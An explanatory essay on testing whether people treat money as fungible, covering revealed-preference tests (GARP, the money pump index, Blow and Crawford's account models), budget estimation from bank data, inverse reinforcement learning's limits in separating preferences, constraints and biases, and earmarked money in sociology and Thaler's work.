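### Two baskets that contradict each other

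Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea, and their prices swap between one week and the next.

| | Price of coffee, tea | Packets of coffee, tea | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1, $2 | 2, 4 | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2, $1 | 4, 2 | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket for $8 and spent the other $2 on more coffee or tea. She chose the week 1 basket, so she must like it strictly better. The same reasoning about week 2 implies that she likes the week 2 basket strictly better, so stable tastes and a single budget cannot together explain both weeks.

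In week t, prices are pₜ and she buys basket qₜ, so she spends pₜ·qₜ. Basket qₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to qₛ if pₜ·qₜ ≥ pₜ·qₛ, meaning she could afford qₛ when she chose qₜ. The preference is strict if qₛ would have cost less. Preferences also carry along chains, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. The coffee and tea data violate GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if qₜ is revealed preferred to qₛ, directly or through a chain, then qₛ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to qₜ.

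The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that data pass GARP exactly when an analyst can find numbers Uₜ and λₜ > 0 for every week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ).

Here Uₜ is the utility of the week t basket and λₜ is the marginal utility of money that week. At week t prices, swapping qₜ for qₛ would change her spending by pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) dollars. Extra units are worth less and less to her, so each added dollar can raise her utility by at most λₜ, and the right side is a ceiling on how good the other basket can be. For the coffee and tea, the inequalities are

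U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. The λs can differ between weeks, but the single-purse assumption requires both goods to have the same λ within a week.

Passing the test means only that some utility function fits the spending data. Tipoe (2017), in *Revealed Preference and Welfare Analysis*, found that most households in a Japanese survey passed, but the ranking implied by their spending generally did not match the happiness they reported. Tipoe attributes the mismatch to errors in the happiness reports.

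### How bad is the contradiction?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so a household that misses by a cent fails just like one that misses by $100. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure the size of a failure by imagining a trader who exploits it. The trader buys each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sells it to the shopper at the prices at which she paid $10. The profit is $2 per basket, or $4 in all. The *money pump index* divides this by what she spent over the two weeks:

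[(10 − 8) + (10 − 8)] / (10 + 10) = 4/20 = 0.2.

For a longer cycle, the analyst adds up the differences between each basket's cost and the next basket's cost at the same prices, then divides the sum by total spending.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city. They totaled purchases over four-week periods so that a household stocking up on cereal would not look inconsistent. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once. Most violations were small, with an average index of about 6%, or $12.80 a month for a household with the average food bill of $213. They were also rare, with a median of 2 out of 325 possible pairs of periods among households with any violation.

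Coupons could explain violations of this size. The data contain shelf prices, but some customers paid less. Echenique and colleagues calculated how large an index these pricing errors could produce in a perfectly consistent household, and none of the violations was too large to explain this way. To reject consistency for even 5% of them, they had to assume errors only a fifth as large as the coupons suggested. However, their calculation favours finding people consistent, and it assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period.

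The results therefore don't support a strong claim about fungibility in either direction. The study covers only food, so a strict grocery account would not show up. It is also unclear how demanding the test was. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their actual food spending at random, only 3 or 4 of the 494 violated GARP. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, warn that a pass may be a great success for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes".

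### One λ for each account

Separate accounts can explain the coffee and tea purchases. Suppose the shopper had $2 for coffee and $8 for tea in week 1, and $8 for coffee and $2 for tea in week 2. The 4 packets of coffee in the week 2 basket would have cost $4 in week 1, twice what the coffee account held. She could not have chosen that basket in week 1 without breaking her own rule, so her week 1 choice no longer shows that she liked it less. Likewise, her tea account in week 2 could not have covered the tea in the week 1 basket.

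Blow and Crawford turn this idea into a test. In their model of *pure accounts*, every good belongs permanently to one account, but the analyst sees neither the grouping nor the balances. The data fit M accounts if the goods can be sorted into M groups so that numbers Uₜ and positive λₜᵐ exist with

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + Σₘ λₜᵐ pₜᵐ·(qₛᵐ − qₜᵐ) for all s and t.

The superscript m marks the prices, goods and λ of account m. With one account, this is Afriat's inequality. With several, a dollar in one account can be worth more than a dollar in another. For the shopper, the inequalities become

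U₂ ≤ U₁ + 2λ₁ᶜ − 4λ₁ᵗ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 4λ₂ᶜ + 2λ₂ᵗ,

where c is coffee and t is tea. They hold if U₁ = U₂, the λ for coffee is 2 in week 1 and 1 in week 2, and the λ for tea is 1 in week 1 and 2 in week 2. These numbers describe someone who values a packet of either drink equally. With a single purse, she would have spent all $10 on the cheaper drink and had 10 packets a week instead of 6.

But this is no evidence that she keeps accounts, because a model with as many accounts as goods fits any data. The analyst can choose each λ to cancel the good's price, so that every packet counts as one unit of utility. The inequality then requires only that the other basket's utility equal this one's plus the difference in packets, which is true if utility is the number of packets. The model also allows the balances to change freely from week to week, and it doesn't explain why her coffee money quadrupled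 when the price of coffee doubled.

The test is more informative with three goods. Suppose she also buys the same amount of bread both weeks. The three goods can be grouped into accounts in five ways. Two of these groupings fail because they put coffee and tea in the same account, with or without bread. The other three pass, so the data suggest that coffee and tea money are separate, but not which of them, if either, also pays for bread. If bread and tea, and then bread and coffee, later showed the same kind of reversal while the remaining good stayed unchanged, every grouping into two pure accounts would fail.

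### When accounts also divide tastes

Pure accounts limit where money can go, but what she buys from one account can still affect what she wants from another. Suppose coffee and tea share an account, milk has its own, and she bought an extra dollar's worth of milk in week 2. A single purse still can't explain the data, because the week 2 basket, including the milk, would have cost $1 less at week 1 prices than she spent in week 1. Pure accounts can explain the data, because having more milk may make her want more coffee.

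Blow and Crawford's model of *separable accounts* excludes this explanation by assuming weak separability, so milk can't affect how she ranks coffee against tea. Each account then has its own utility numbers and its own inequalities:

Uₛᵐ ≤ Uₜᵐ + λₜᵐ pₜᵐ·(qₛᵐ − qₜᵐ) for every account m and all s and t.

The only requirement is that the purchases within each account pass GARP on their own. Data that fit separable accounts always fit pure accounts with the same grouping, but the reverse does not always hold. A couple would also pass if one partner bought all the food and the other all the clothes, each with consistent tastes. An analyst who finds separable accounts may therefore be seeing two people's choices rather than one person's mental accounting.

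### Money with a label

In the model of *labelled income*, the analyst knows how much of the money carries a label, such as a winter fuel payment, and the recipient feels obliged to spend at least that much on the named category A. This gives

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) − μₜ pₜᴬ·(qₛᴬ − qₜᴬ), with μₜ ≥ 0.

The multiplier μ measures how strongly the label affects the choice. (Blow and Crawford print a plus sign before μ, but a rule to spend *at least* a given sum implies a minus.) If a pensioner gets £200 for fuel and spends exactly £200 on it, her last pound of fuel may be worth less to her than a pound spent elsewhere, only λ − μ. If she spends £250, the obligation has no effect, so μ must be zero and the ordinary inequality applies.

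The model does not allow for a label that changes the spending of someone who already spends more than the labelled amount, yet most American food-benefit recipients responded in this way. If such a household's spending passes the model's test, that does not show that the label had no effect.

### Planning by category with a single purse

A household can divide its money into categories before it shops and still treat all of it as interchangeable, if it sets the category totals optimally. Economists call this *two-stage budgeting*. Blow and Crawford include two versions as benchmarks, to distinguish people who plan in stages from people whose accounts keep them from treating money as interchangeable.

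In the *weakly separable* benchmark, doubling an account's money doubles everything bought from it. The inequalities for separable accounts still hold within each account, together with

Uₜᵐ = λₜᵐ pₜᵐ·qₜᵐ.

This lets the analyst treat a whole account as a single good, with quantity Uₜᵐ and price 1/λₜᵐ. The quantities and prices of these composite goods must also pass GARP, which tests how the household divided its money between accounts. If coffee and tea each have their own account, the composite goods are the same as the original goods, so the shopper fails as before.

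The *additive* benchmark drops the doubling requirement, but the utilities of the accounts must simply add up, and all accounts must have the same λ in a given week:

Uₛᵐ ≤ Uₜᵐ + λₜ pₜᵐ·(qₛᵐ − qₜᵐ) for every account m and all s and t.

(The paper mistakenly swaps Uₛ and Uₜ in both benchmarks.) The shopper also fails this benchmark, because her coffee purchases require λ₁ to be at least twice λ₂, while her tea purchases require λ₂ to be at least twice λ₁.

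Data that fit either benchmark also fit separable accounts. To show that someone's money is non-fungible, the analyst therefore has to show both that her purchases make sense within each account and that she did not divide her money optimally between accounts.

### Searching for the accounts

For a given grouping, the inequalities for pure or separable accounts are quick to check because they are linear in the unknown Us and λs. Checking every grouping is hard because there are so many. A supermarket sells thousands of goods, and the number of groupings, called a Bell number, is 5 for three goods, 115,975 for ten and 4,213,597 for twelve.

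When several groupings pass, Blow and Crawford suggest choosing the one with the smallest *Selten area*, the share of all the purchases the person could have made that would also have passed. If almost any basket fits a grouping, its area is close to 1 and passing is little evidence for it. Giving each good its own account always produces an area of 1, so the analyst would prefer any passing grouping with an area below 1.

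For larger problems, they propose a greedy search. The software starts from a sensible grouping, such as the supermarket's own departments, and tries every way of moving one good to a different account. It adopts the passing grouping with the smallest area if that improves on the current grouping, and repeats until no single move helps. With ten goods in three accounts, there are only 20 ways to move a good to another existing account, so each round takes little computation.

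The search can stop too early, since a better grouping may require moving two goods at once. If neither the starting point nor any of its neighbours passes, the software stops without a result, even though a grouping that fits may exist. Trying thousands of groupings also makes it more likely that a random record will pass at least one, and the Selten area of the chosen grouping does not account for this. An analyst could guard against this by choosing the grouping on one year's purchases and testing it on the next year's. Blow and Crawford derive the tests but do not apply them to any purchases.

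### Accounts that leave no contradiction

The shopper failed GARP because her accounts changed. If they had stayed at $2 for coffee and $8 for tea, she would have bought the same basket in week 1, but 1 packet of coffee and 8 of tea in week 2. That second basket would have cost $17 in week 1, so she could not have afforded it then. Her choices would not contradict each other, and her money pump index would be zero.

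GARP can't detect separate accounts when total spending is constant, each account holds one good and the budgets are fixed. A consumer with a single purse who spends constant shares of her money, as in the Cobb-Douglas example, would buy exactly the same things, however long the record is and however much prices move.

When total spending changes, fixed accounts can cause a violation, but it may be small. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 a packet, and someone with $10 spends $2 on coffee and $8 on tea. Later coffee costs $2, tea costs $4 and she has $37. She still spends $2 on coffee and spends the other $35 on tea, so she buys 1 packet of coffee and 8.75 of tea. That basket would have cost $9.75 at the old prices, and her old basket would cost $36 at the new ones, so she fails GARP. But the index is only (0.25 + 1)/47, or about 2.7%, even though she kept the same rule while prices and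 income rose sharply. That is less than half the average in the supermarket data. A high consistency score therefore doesn't prove that someone treats her money as fungible.

### Estimating budgets from weekly spending

Pretnar, Olivola and Montgomery (2021) try to estimate the hidden budgets directly in *Two-stage Budgeting with Bounded Rationality*, a later version of their prepaid-card study. It covers 2,509 people, with a median income of $460 a week, over 71,859 customer-weeks between 2013 and 2016. The researchers chose customers who seemed to use the card as their only bank account, and sorted their spending into groceries, petrol and other car costs, restaurants, and everything else.

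In their model, a customer's spending on a category in week t is

xₜ = θₜℓₜ + γaₜ + ζₜ.

The first term is her budget, a share θ of her income ℓ. The last reflects a surprise, such as a friend's visit. The middle term carries over a, last week's planned spending minus actual spending. Suppose she plans to spend $46 on restaurants, a tenth of her income, but spends $66. Then a is −$20, and if γ = 1 she plans to spend $26 the following week. Each week she reconsiders a given category's budget with some probability. If she does, she picks the share that maximises her expected utility from goods and savings. Otherwise she keeps last week's share.

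Nobody recorded these budgets, so Pretnar and colleagues estimate them with Bayesian methods. They start with a range of plausible values for every unknown. They then draw budgets, revision dates and tastes 100,000 times, favouring combinations that fit both the spending and the starting assumptions. The final draws show which values are plausible and how uncertain the estimates are. The model has about 4.7 million unknowns but only about 287,000 spending figures to estimate them from, or about 16 unknowns per figure. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the model, as in the earlier version.

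On average, customers changed about 2.5 of their four budgets a week, or 1.7 counting only changes of more than 5% of income. They changed all four in just over 15% of weeks, or in fewer than 5% of weeks counting only those larger changes. Pretnar and colleagues take this as evidence that people consider only some of their budgets at a time.

Comparing versions of the model makes this less convincing. The full version scored best on one measure of fit, but its average error for a category was 23.6% of a customer's income. The error was 14.8% for a version in which everyone reconsiders every budget every week, and 13.1% without any carry-over from the previous week. The full version also fixes γ at 1 rather than estimating it, which amounts to assuming that people make up for overspending in full. Finally, a lasting shift in spending counts as a new budget in the model, but a new taste or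 a longer commute could cause the same shift.

The researchers then simulated an app that got everyone to reconsider every budget weekly. About 70% of customers were no better off, and around 0.5% went bankrupt because they kept raising their budgets. This is a useful warning to app designers, but the model's prediction was not tested on real customers.

### Why bank records are not enough

To run GARP or Blow and Crawford's tests, an analyst has to work out what a basket would have cost at another week's prices. That requires the price and quantity of each item, and even good shopping data have gaps. Crawford and Polisson's *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (2016) describes a British shopper who scanned 2,901 different products over 207 days. Her record shows a product's price only on days she bought it, so 98.4% of the prices were missing.

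Filling in missing prices with those other shoppers paid is risky because the same purchases can pass GARP with one set of guesses and fail with another, as Tipoe notes. Crawford and Polisson instead ask whether *any* prices for the items not bought would make the purchases consistent. A shopper can still fail this test. If she buys no biscuits in either of two weeks, the price of biscuits doesn't affect the cost of either basket, so it can't remove a contradiction between her other purchases. But if she buys something whose price is never recorded, any behaviour passes.

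Bank records show the total paid but not item prices. Pretnar and colleagues fill this gap with official price indices and an assumed utility function. They use the same food index for groceries and restaurants, so the relative price of the two never changes in their data. They therefore can't use price changes to estimate how readily people switch between cooking and eating out.

| Method | Data needed | What it can find |
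|---|---|---|
| GARP and the money pump index (Echenique and colleagues) | Price and quantity of each item in every period | Purchases that contradict a single budget, and by how much |
| Pure or separable accounts (Blow and Crawford) | The same, over the periods in which the person budgets | Groupings of goods that could explain the contradictions |
| Labelled income (Blow and Crawford) | The same, plus the labelled amount | Periods in which the label may have forced up spending |
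| Test with missing prices (Crawford and Polisson) | Quantities of all items, and prices of those bought | Contradictions that no missing price could remove |
| Estimated budgets (Pretnar and colleagues) | Weekly spending by category, income, balances and price indices | Likely budgets and revision dates, if the model is right |

Nearly every customer would pass a GARP test run on a few months of bank data with spending categories as goods and official indices as prices, including customers who keep their rent, food and holiday money in separate envelopes. Over a few months those indices hardly move, while a customer's total spending often changes a lot. If she spends $1,000 in January and $1,100 in February at the same prices, she could not have afforded February's basket in January, so the two months can't violate GARP whatever she buys.

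## Why spending alone cannot separate preferences, constraints and biases

Suppose the data are good enough for the tests, and the tests point to a separate restaurant account. The household with $1,000 a month spends $200 on restaurants and never more than that. The analyst has good evidence that the account exists, but three quite different kinds of household could have produced the same spending record.

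The Archers, the Bakers and the Coles are three households with the same tastes as the invented household, so each would spend $300 on restaurants if it had a single budget for all its spending.

The Archers like to keep their money apart. Each restaurant dollar above $200 bothers them and takes d units off their utility, so if they spend r dollars on restaurants and e on everything else,

U = 0.3 ln(r) + 0.7 ln(e) − d·max(0, r − 200).

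At $200, moving another dollar to restaurants would gain them 0.0015 − 0.000875 = 0.000625 before subtracting d. If d is at least that large, they stop at $200, and they are doing what they want.

The Bakers, who have no such feeling, set a $200 limit because they tend to overspend when they eat out. They would keep it even if someone showed them what they give up by doing so. The Coles set the same limit in a year when they had less money and never reconsidered it. They would drop it if they noticed what they were giving up.

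Each household needs different advice, but we can't tell from the record which one it came from, or even how much that household likes restaurants. With a firm $200 limit, any restaurant weight of 0.2 or more produces the same spending.

More months of the same spending data wouldn't separate preferences, constraints and biases. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that when two possible worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the archive is.

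### Any taste fits some way of deciding

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function, its term for utility, from behaviour. Its methods usually assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is.

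They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner contains all of her skill and biases, and it turns any reward function into a *policy*, a full list of what she would do in every situation. They then assume the observer knows her policy π perfectly. No bank knows nearly this much, since π covers what she would do at every income and after every message.

A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward has a compatible planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π. The Coles might hate restaurants and go anyway, out of a habit that has nothing to do with what they like. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

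That explanation is silly, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Anyone who has a program for a compatible pair can get the policy by adding one short step, which is to apply p to R. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are barely longer than the policy:

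- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

A preference for short programs puts all three at or near the top of the list.

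Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a taste from its opposite. If you reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of any reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A household that loves restaurants and plans well is therefore about as simple to describe as one that hates restaurants and consistently plans against its own preferences.

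The argument's last step is that a pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and in which situations. People disagree about this across cultures, and individuals even contradict themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and it is the weakest part of the paper. The result about opposite tastes doesn't depend on it.

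Choosing the simpler model can also mislead an analyst in more ordinary cases. When income is constant, a single-purse model fits the Bakers' spending perfectly with one number, a restaurant weight of 0.2. The correct description needs two, a weight of 0.3 and a limit of $200.

### What assumptions and other data can add

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that someone could design a language in which the right pair is the shortest, but the designer would have to know the right pair first. They also considered counting a program's running time and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but concluded that neither would solve the problem.

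A better reply is that people constantly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The two call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a plausible reward and as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, will suffice to infer the rest.

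A modest assumption, such as that people don't systematically seek out what they hate, is enough to rule out the worst of the absurd pairs. Mental accounts are a harder case because the Archers, the Bakers and the Coles are all ordinary, so choosing between them requires a stronger assumption.

Assuming near-rational choice works well for some purposes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' tastes from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred rewards are almost always wrong too, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the rewards. Its own method learns the model of behaviour from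 data.

How much an analyst can recover depends on what she assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what works. If the analyst assumes only that the learner's average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero, she can learn which action the learner favours in each situation, but generally nothing more about the other actions. That is enough to predict a purchase, but not how much the person would pay for it. To learn how much worse the other actions are, she needs a stronger assumption, such as a fixed formula by which people choose better options more often.

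Even assuming the exact form of a bias may not be enough to separate it from preferences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and who misperceives some of the results. Suppose a diner enjoys 80% of her meals at one restaurant but registers only half of the good meals she has at any restaurant. Biechy and colleagues prove that she makes the same choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased diner who enjoys 40%. In simulations of up to 800 choices per user, their classifiers did no better than chance at telling the two apart. The bias here concerns memories of meals rather than money, but an analyst looking for a mistaken budget has the same difficulty.

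Biechy and colleagues had more success with confirmation bias, where a user who expects a good result tends to see one. An observer can identify such a user by making the chosen option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user would give up on it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row largely separated the two types. They say that even this would be far too disruptive in practice, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They did not test the method on people, and they leave open whether ordinary observation could detect this bias.

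Another possibility is to examine how the person reached the decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action, and someone who could read her reasoning would know which one she had. A budgeting app has weak evidence of this kind if it logs whether a household looked at its full balance before turning down a dinner.

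Sometimes the analyst doesn't need to separate the explanations. Suppose a woman buys lunch at a noodle shop and never at the sushi bar, either because she dislikes sushi or because she has never noticed the sushi bar. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that purchase data can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions. But if noodles go up by $3, the money she would need to be as well off as before is the same in both cases. An analyst can calculate the distribution of these amounts across a population from the share of people who would choose each option at the relevant prices and incomes. Whether to tell her about the sushi bar, however, depends on which explanation is true.

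The method requires that the price change not alter people's lists of options, but with a category budget, it can. If the woman has $16 left for lunches and noodles rise from $15 to $18, they drop off her list. Bhattacharya and Martin can then only bound the results, and her loss could be much larger than the $3 price increase.

They also show how a large subsidy could reveal which options people overlook. If everyone who considered an option would choose it at a large enough subsidy, then anyone who still doesn't choose it can't be considering it. That premise is another assumption about tastes.

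### Inferring what is off limits

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to find limits like the Bakers' $200 one by inferring from a person's behaviour which actions they treat as forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The software starts with a known reward function and works out the best behaviour. If that behaviour includes something the person never does, the software marks it as forbidden and works out the best behaviour again. It stops when its behaviour matches the person's.

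With weights of 0.3 on restaurants and 0.7 on other spending, the software would predict that the Bakers spend $300 on restaurants. Since they actually spend $200, it would infer that anything above $200 is forbidden. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it would predict $200 and find no limit. The analyst therefore has to specify the household's tastes in advance, even though those are what the analyst wanted to learn. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers usually assume the rewards are known because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behaviour.

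Even if an analyst knows a household's tastes, several different limits may be consistent with its spending. At an income of $1,000, "at most $200 on restaurants" and "at least $800 on everything else" both cap restaurant spending at $200. If income rises to $1,200, a household with the first limit still spends $200 on restaurants, while a household with the second spends the $360 it wants. Analysts commonly look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour, but this again relies on a preference for simplicity, which doesn't favour either limit in this example.

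A penalty can lead to the same choices as a prohibition. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who always takes a detour that earns 9 over a direct path that earns 10. Either something on the direct path is forbidden, or crossing it carries a penalty of more than 1. A penalty of 1.5, for example, would reduce the value of the direct path to 8.5. If the detour earns only 8 in a new environment, an expert who obeys a prohibition still takes it, but one who weighs a penalty of 1.5 switches to the direct path.

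The Archers' and the Bakers' spending can diverge in the same way. If the Archers' d is 0.0007, both households spend $200 at an income of $1,000. At $1,200, another restaurant dollar is worth more to the Archers than the discomfort it causes, so they go up to about $213 while the Bakers stay at $200. If d is 0.001, the Archers don't go above $200 until their income passes $1,600. If d is 0.0015 or more, they don't go above $200 at any income, because a restaurant dollar beyond the first 200 never adds more than 0.0015. A rise in income can therefore distinguish a dislike from a limit only if the dislike is mild.

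Predicting how people will behave under a new limit takes more information than describing how they behave under the current one. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that a learned reward carries over reliably to new constraints and circumstances only if it matches the true reward, apart from a constant added to every value. In theory, observing people in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward this closely. But *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the learned reward nearly explains behaviour in both environments and still does very badly in a third. An analyst who had seen the Bakers at two incomes should therefore be cautious about predicting what they would do with a $250 limit.

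### Evidence from outside the record

An analyst who can do more than watch has better options. The table applies five of them to the three households.

| Evidence | Preference (the Archers) | Constraint (the Bakers) | Bias (the Coles) | Readings that still agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to $1,200 | A little above $200 if the dislike is mild, $200 if it is strong | $200 until they set a new limit | $200 until they notice the cost | Constraint and bias, and preference too if the dislike is strong |
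| $100 of their usual pay arrives labelled "restaurants" | More than $200, if what they dislike is using money against its label | $200, if the limit covers all restaurant spending | More than $200, until they see that their total is unchanged | Preference and bias |
| A reminder of the whole budget and what the limit costs | $200 | $200 | Towards $300 | Preference and constraint |
| An offer to block restaurant payments above $200, or to lift such a block | Don't care, and spend $200 either way | Want the block and keep it | May accept the block, but lift it once they know the cost | Constraint and bias, if the offer doesn't mention the cost |
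| A direct question about why they stop at $200 | "Going over would bother us" | "We'd enjoy more, but we want a limit" | "We can't afford more" | Any two, if they guess at their reasons |

The reminder and the offer work best together. If the household spends more after the reminder, that favours bias. If it doesn't, and then pays a small fee for the block, that favours a constraint, since the Archers would gain nothing from the block. The relabelling is weaker evidence because it does little to show why labels matter to a household, though it is good at showing that they do, which a single-purse model rules out.

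None of these is foolproof. A household that deletes the reminder unread looks the same as one that reads it and stands by its limit. A household may accept a block only because the app recommended it. Direct questions are easy to ask and deserve more use, but people's accounts of their own reasons can shift. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices after hearing an argument for the other answer.

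Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer knows how the household would respond to every reminder, offer and question. Higher spending after a reminder is evidence of a bias only if the analyst assumes that people choose better when they can see the whole budget. Most people would rightly accept that assumption, but it doesn't come from the data.

Sometimes it isn't enough either. Suppose the Coles see the reminder, spend $300 a month on restaurants for two months, then go back to $200 and ask the app to block anything more. Perhaps the reminder corrected a mistake and they have slipped back into an old habit. Or perhaps they tried living without the limit and found they needed it. They knew the cost both times. The analyst could ask them, and their answer would be new evidence. Without it, the analyst has to judge which of the two decisions should count, because the transactions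 don't show which one should.

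## Treating separate accounts as preferences

The Archers, who are invented, stop spending on restaurants at $200 because going over would bother them. Many real people care about where their money came from and what it is for. If separate accounts reflect preferences, a model should treat that concern as one of the person's tastes.

### Gifts, tithes and side money

Much of the evidence for this reading comes from sociology. In *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994), Viviana Zelizer describes how American families, charities and governments *earmarked* money, treating a wife's earnings, a gift or poor relief as different kinds of money with different proper uses. Kirkus Reviews cites her example that nobody expects the recipient of a birthday cheque to spend it on groceries. The money could buy groceries, but spending it that way might hurt the person who gave it. In *Twenty Years After The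 Social Meaning of Money*, Zelizer regrets using the phrase "special monies", because it led readers to think that only gifts and household money carry meanings, not wages or business payments.

*Economics and the Social Meaning of Money* (Morduch 2015) describes Susan, who took part in a project that followed the finances of 235 American households for a year. When she was in prison, her husband sent her $50 gifts, and she gave part of each to prisoners who had nobody to send them money. He was unhappy because he had meant the money for her. Susan was used to tithing, giving a tenth of her income to the church, and sharing the $50 made it feel like her own income. But she was unsure whether she owed a tithe on Social Security. A model that gave her one general taste for giving could not represent that doubt.

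In the other case, Antonio's regular pay covers the family's bills, and what he earns fixing motorcycles on the side goes on "fun stuff". Morduch points out that this earmark may not change what they buy. Antonio and his wife Dolores may have chosen the arrangement because the side money roughly matched what they wanted to spend on fun anyway. If so, a single-purse model will predict their purchases well enough. A busy summer for motorcycle repairs would test this. If the side money doubles and spending on fun doubles with it, although the family's total income has risen only slightly, the source of the money probably affects how they spend it.

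### An inheritance for a daughter's education

Suppose a woman inherits $40,000 from her mother, who asked her to spend it on her granddaughter's education. The request is not legally binding. The woman keeps the money in an ordinary savings account at 4% interest. When she needs $10,000 for a car, she borrows it for a year at 9%, which costs her $500 more than using the savings would.

A single-purse model treats the $40,000 as general cash. It can explain the loan only if she greatly values having money in reserve, so it predicts that she will borrow for college fees too. But when a $10,000 bill for fees arrives, she pays it from the inheritance the same day. A budgeting app built on the model would also advise her to pay off the car loan from her savings, which she would see as taking her daughter's money.

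The logit model from earlier needs one more term to describe her. If she makes purchase j with money labelled ℓ, its utility without the noise is

Vⱼℓ = β·xⱼ − λpⱼ + mⱼℓpⱼ.

The number m measures how well the purchase matches the label. It is zero for ordinary money, positive if the label makes a dollar easier to spend on this purchase, and negative if the label makes it harder. If we measure utility in dollars, so that λ = 1, then m = −0.2 means an inherited dollar spent on the car costs her as much as $1.20 of her wages.

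Her choices put limits on m. She paid $500 to avoid spending $10,000 of the inheritance on a car, so m for the car is −0.05 or lower. She did not pay to avoid spending the inheritance on fees, so m for fees is −0.05 or higher. If she would have used the inheritance for the car rather than borrow at 14%, then m for the car is −0.10 or higher. To estimate m more exactly, an analyst needs to know which money funded each purchase, and needs similar purchases in which the cost of using the other money varied.

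Even these data could mislead, since money may go to the daughter because her mother controls it, not because of its label. Morduch cites research from Brazil in which income had about twenty times the effect on children's survival when the mother held it as when the father did. He suggests checking whether one person treats two of her own streams of income differently, with total spending held constant because people sensibly save more of a windfall than of a regular wage. If the woman would put a $10,000 work bonus towards the car but not $10,000 of the inheritance, neither control nor the size of the windfall explains the difference.

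Self-control might still explain why some people borrow when they have savings. Thaler describes a couple who borrowed $11,000 for a car at 15% while their $15,000 of savings for a holiday home earned 10%. They feared that if they emptied the savings account, they would never refill it. If the bank offered to refill it automatically from their pay, they should no longer have a reason to borrow. A woman who thinks the money she holds is not hers to lend might refuse the same offer.

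### Good deals and the pain of paying

People can also care about the terms of a purchase apart from the good itself. Thaler calls the value of the good compared with its price *acquisition utility*, and the value of the deal *transaction utility*. He writes their sum as

w = v(p̄, −p) + v(−p : −p*).

Here p is the price, p̄ is the amount of money that would please the buyer as much as getting the good for free, and p* is the *reference price*, the price she expects or thinks fair. The function v turns gains and losses into value, and gives losses more weight. If it weighted them equally, the formula would simplify to (p̄ − p) + (p* − p). Thaler notes that one could also multiply the second term by a weight, g. Setting g = 0 gives the standard theory, and he reserves g > 1 for "pathological bargain hunters".

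Suppose a coat is worth $50 to a shopper, it costs $60, she believes the usual price is $100, and g = 0.5. The total is −10 + 20 = 10, so she buys it. An analyst who ignores the appeal of the deal will conclude that the coat is worth at least $60 to her, and will wrongly expect her to buy it in a shop where $60 is the normal price. To estimate g, the analyst would need cases like these, where the price shoppers expect varies while the actual price stays the same.

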